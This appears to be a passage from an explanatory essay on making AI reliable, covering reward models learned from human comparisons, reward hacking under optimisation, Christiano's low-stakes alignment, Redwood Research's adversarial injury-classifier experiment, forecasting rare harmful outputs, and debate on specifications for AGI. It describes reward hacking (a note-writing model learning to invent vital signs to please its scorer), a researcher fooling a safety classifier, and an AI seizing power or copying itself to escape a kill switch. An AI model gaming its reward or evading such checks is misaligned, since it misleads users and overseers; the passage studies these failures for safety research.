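The proof applies to a description of the car, which may differ from the real car. On an icy road the brakes won't reach the stated rate, so the proof guarantees nothing. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a more fundamental problem than mistakes in the proof, which better techniques can reduce. Engineers therefore still have to test whether the assumptions hold and how often they fail in use. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to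 suit it from the start.

Neural networks for perception are much harder to verify than a braking rule. The National Academies found in 2025 that researchers were testing verification tools on small image datasets, and that the tools could only handle networks orders of magnitude smaller than the best perception models. The tools also tend to prove properties about small changes to an image's pixels, which don't represent a change in the weather. If engineers use a generative model to simulate realistic weather instead, the proof depends on how closely the simulated weather matches real weather.

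## Objectives learned from human judgment in language models

Engineers can prove a braking rule correct because they can write down what the brake must do, but nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer. Developers of language models therefore learn the training objective from people's judgments, so any gap in those judgments becomes a gap in the objective.

### Learning a score from comparisons

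A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then on example answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives two reasons for training it further. Qualities such as tone and safety have no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

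Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In one public dataset, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The preferred answer came from the other model, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l the other one, the loss is

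$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. When two dangerous answers are compared, one is still labeled as better, and the loss doesn't reflect that both were unacceptable.

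Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original's. A larger β weakens the penalty, so optimization is stronger.

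### Low training error and high regret

Like any model trained to minimize average loss, a reward model learns little about rare cases. If it overrates a rare kind of answer, training the language model on its scores makes that kind more common, which researchers call reward hacking. A pedestrian detector's mistakes, by contrast, don't make pedestrians in dark clothing more common. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons collected beforehand doesn't guarantee accuracy on the answers the trained language model will give.

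Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a simplified case in which a language model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times and a good answer otherwise. A good answer has a true value of 0 and a harmful one −1. The reward model scores good answers correctly but gives harmful ones +1. Its mean squared error on the language model's answers is only 0.00004. If raters compare 10,000 random pairs of these answers, there is about an 82 percent chance that they never see a harmful one.

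With the penalty above, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The share of harmful answers then depends on β.

| β | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 15 | 97% |

The reward model is the same in every row.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Regret is the amount by which the trained model falls short of the one that training on the true values would have produced, with the penalty counted for both. If h is the true value and ρ is the distribution of the answers that people labelled, then

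$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\;C\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(h-r)$$

The variance measures the reward model's error on the labelled answers. C is the largest factor by which any answer is more common in a model's output than among the labelled answers, where the model can be the trained one, the ideal one or any of a range between them. In the example with β = 15, C is about 97,000 and the bound is then 29. The actual regret is about 1.7, so the bound is loose, but it shows why a low average error gives little assurance when C can be this large.

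The same thing can happen without further training in systems that generate n answers and return the one the reward model scores highest. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the reward model scores the chosen answer above an ordinary one with probability n/(n + 1), while regret can grow roughly with the square root of n. In the example, the reward model picks a harmful answer whenever there is one, which happens about 0.1 percent of the time with 100 answers and about 9.5 percent of the time with 10,000.

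### When the danger shrinks

The simplest protection is a stronger penalty, since at β = 5 the model in the example is still harmless almost all the time. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

The penalty may also fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original. It also proves a favourable result for light-tailed errors, in which loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true value. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to be light-tailed. But training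 can still go wrong with light-tailed errors if they fall on the worst answers, as in the example above, where no error is larger than 2.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers, so a reward model that scores those answers too low can speed up improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves, for a simplified language model, that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can lead to much slower improvement than one that ranks most pairs wrongly. This happens when the accurate reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model currently produces. An engineer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons may therefore choose badly, even if the comparisons contain no mistakes.

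Developers can also reduce C by collecting labels on the kinds of answers that training is likely to produce. Usually they train the model, have people compare its answers, retrain the reward model and repeat, which is expensive. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a cheaper method called envelope sampling. They first optimize a model against the flawed score, then choose some of its answers for labelling, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. They use these labels to correct the score before the final training run.

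In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring model overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Before training, 1.6 percent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers revised the scoring instructions using eight graded notes, then trained the writing model. The share rose to 19.8 percent when the eight notes came from the model's ordinary output, but fell to 1.0 percent with envelope sampling.

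A stronger language model graded those notes instead of a physician, so the experiment measured agreement with that model's judgment. The theory also assumes that the true values lie within a limited distance of the flawed score, which developers usually can't check. The method resembles the search that Uesato and colleagues used for simulated robots, because both concentrate a small number of labels or tests where failures are likely.

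Liu and colleagues describe two more options. Developers can average several reward models or subtract a measure of uncertainty from the score. This helps only if the models disagree where they are wrong. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, which is much harder to fool but leaves out qualities it does not test, such as safety and tone.

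### Errors that further training can correct

Repeated retraining works if developers can tolerate the mistakes the model makes in the meantime. In *Low-stakes alignment*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses this condition to divide the alignment problem. A setting is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a long period. Developers can then train the model on the decisions that actually arise. When conditions change, the model does badly for a while and then adapts, and the total harm stays small.

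Suppose a model makes T decisions, the developers need k decisions' worth of time to retrain it, and ρ is the most that one decision can cost. Christiano aims for a total loss, compared with a model that does what its developers want, of no more than about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Ignoring constants, with k = 10 the formula allows a total loss of 10,000ρ over a million decisions, or an average of 1 percent of ρ per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the allowed average falls to 0.1 percent of ρ. That is a good result if ρ is a minor annoyance to a user, but if ρ is a death, the formula allows 10,000 deaths in the first million decisions.

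Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly. The argument also assumes, by design, that the developers have a good objective. In a low-stakes setting, finding that objective is most of the remaining problem, and researchers can then study it separately from rare disasters.

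A system can be unsafe even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps, and people can't understand any single step well enough to notice that things are getting worse.

In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do irreversible damage before anyone retrains the model. Average performance then matters less than the probability of avoiding such damage at every step, which Plaut and colleagues studied. Many systems fall between high-stakes and low-stakes settings. Waymo could correct its cars' behaviour around school buses with an update, but the first violation could have killed a child.

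### An early experiment on high-stakes reliability

Christiano also proposed an experiment on the high-stakes half of the problem, and the nonprofit Redwood Research carried it out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the system was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that a continuation contained an injury, and the system discarded any continuation above a threshold. Every injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

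They tried to eliminate the misses with adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that a model gets wrong and add them to the training data. Contractors first wrote stories that fooled the classifier, and another language model paraphrased these stories. The contractors then used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's estimate.

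| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations discarded | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to fool the classifier with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The random test was too small to show a modest improvement. If training had halved the true miss rate, the researchers would have expected one miss instead of two, but would still have seen two or more about a quarter of the time. The test required 100,033 labelled story excerpts because few of them contained an injury.

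Most of the reliability came from the threshold, which the researchers set at about 0.18 percent because it was the lowest value that barely affected the quality of the stories. By Elkan's rule, that threshold would suit a calibrated classifier if missing an injury were about 550 times as bad as discarding a harmless sentence. The system could discard a quarter of harmless sentences because it could generate replacements, but a car can't treat a quarter of empty roads as dangerous.

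Later that year, Redwood Research acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced an injury. It also expressed regret that the original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 percent, low enough to let the continuation through.

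Redwood Research suggested several reasons. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, so the classifier had not trained on blatant ones like this. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognize the style of the attacks without getting better at recognizing injuries. It was small, with 304 million parameters, and had not learned the adversarial examples well. At a threshold of 50 percent, it would have passed more than 99 percent of a separate set of the tool-assisted examples, most of which contained injuries.

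Redwood Research left open whether adversarial training can work, since better choices might have given a better result. But the doubling of the time contractors needed to find a successful attack was evidence mainly about the kinds of attack they had already used.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Each random test in that experiment produced only a yes or a no. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test by measuring how close a model comes to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

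Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), while a developer who expects 100,000 queries wants to know Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to argue that for large n

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-b}$$

where A and b are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line. They fit the line to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it. For example, suppose −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in n.

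| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | forecast |

The model might well behave perfectly in a test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries. The trend suggests that among 100,000 queries, one will produce the behaviour more than a third of the times it is asked.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

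The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

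Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and checked them for a key word. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks also add up over many queries, as they do over the steps of a long task. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well.

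The method needs far fewer tests than the rule of three, but only if the trend continues. It was checked for increases of up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, whereas widely used models answer billions. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same distribution. In deployment, attackers change their methods when one fails and users find new uses for a model, and a forecast based on past queries can't account for new kinds of requests.

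### How consistent current models are

Today's best models still get easy questions wrong on rare occasions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the paper used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each variant.

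The last column shows what the 16-try score would be if every try had the same independent chance of failure.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
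| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The first five models are the best in the study and average 86 percent for all 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on all 16.

The models do better than they would if their failures were independent, because the failures cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A system that asks the same model several times and takes the most common answer can reduce the occasional errors, but it will repeat the consistent ones.

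Using a different model may not help either. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models rarely failed the other three. People make different mistakes, so a person can catch errors that a second model would share. In a larger set of candidate questions, people were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models.

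These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. A single person also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three of four people solved.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its 16-try score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

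The test covers single answers without tools. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, has more chances to fail. If a task had 50 independent steps, each with a 97.8 percent chance of success, and the agent could not correct errors, it would complete the whole task only 33 percent of the time. Real agents can check their work and retry, so their reliability also depends on how many of their errors they notice.

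### Whether a written specification could make advanced AI reliable

If learned objectives leave such gaps, developers might do better to write down what they want, as other engineers do. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued for this in posts in 2021 and 2022. Achiam imagined "hundreds of pages of documentation" setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use. Achiam also called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made.

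In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies by describing an engineering firm where he used to work as a physicist. Engineers there built devices that had to work the first time, including an instrument for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They understood each device well enough to predict its measurements, and compared those predictions with test results to find what they had overlooked.

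Byrnes argues that this can't work the same way for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the work of highly capable people in almost any field. Such a system might found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because that kind of business didn't exist yet. Much of the system's value would come from doing things its developers hadn't thought of.

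Byrnes still considers the engineering practices necessary, because an AGI that could seize power irreversibly would also have to behave well the first time, and they are the only known way to give it a chance of doing so. A useful specification would probably have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write or test such a specification.

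Several readers objected that developers need to specify only what the system must not do, and that the law already provides a long list. Byrnes answers that a capable system told to obey the letter of the rules will find loopholes, and that if developers could make it obey the spirit of the rules, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough. The second claim seems hasty, because people who sincerely want to follow a rule still disagree about what it requires, and a longer text can settle some of those disagreements. But a longer text doesn't make the system want to follow the rule, which is Byrnes's main concern.

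Another reader pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering requests such as medical advice or help with a bioweapon, and that these specifications get longer as the models improve. Developers can watch how people use a chatbot, find a gap and retrain the model. Much of what a chatbot does is low-stakes in Christiano's sense, so success there is weak evidence about a system that can do irreversible harm before anyone corrects it.

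A third objection is that engineers could make a model extremely reliable on narrow tasks, for instance by making it resist a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compares this to a car tested only on a dry indoor track, which may fail as soon as it is driven in cold rain. The results of Kelly and colleagues offer some support for his point on a much smaller scale. When one of the twelve best models failed on any question in a family of four variants, it usually answered three of them correctly on every try and failed only on the other one.

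One reader with experience of large computer systems suggested that if 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data centre behave well, engineers might use redundancy to build a reliable system from them, as they do with unreliable machines. If three AIs each failed independently once in 1,000 decisions, a majority would fail about three times in a million. But copies of one model have the same parameters, and even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the actual failure rate could be close to one in 1,000.

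Other readers proposed specifying the AI's surroundings instead of the AI itself. One cited the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose methods start by identifying the outcomes to prevent and the states in which they could occur. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, engineers try to keep the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another reader suggested a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers can specify and test such a switch far more easily than an AI's motives, but it would work only if someone recognized in time that they needed to use it and the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.
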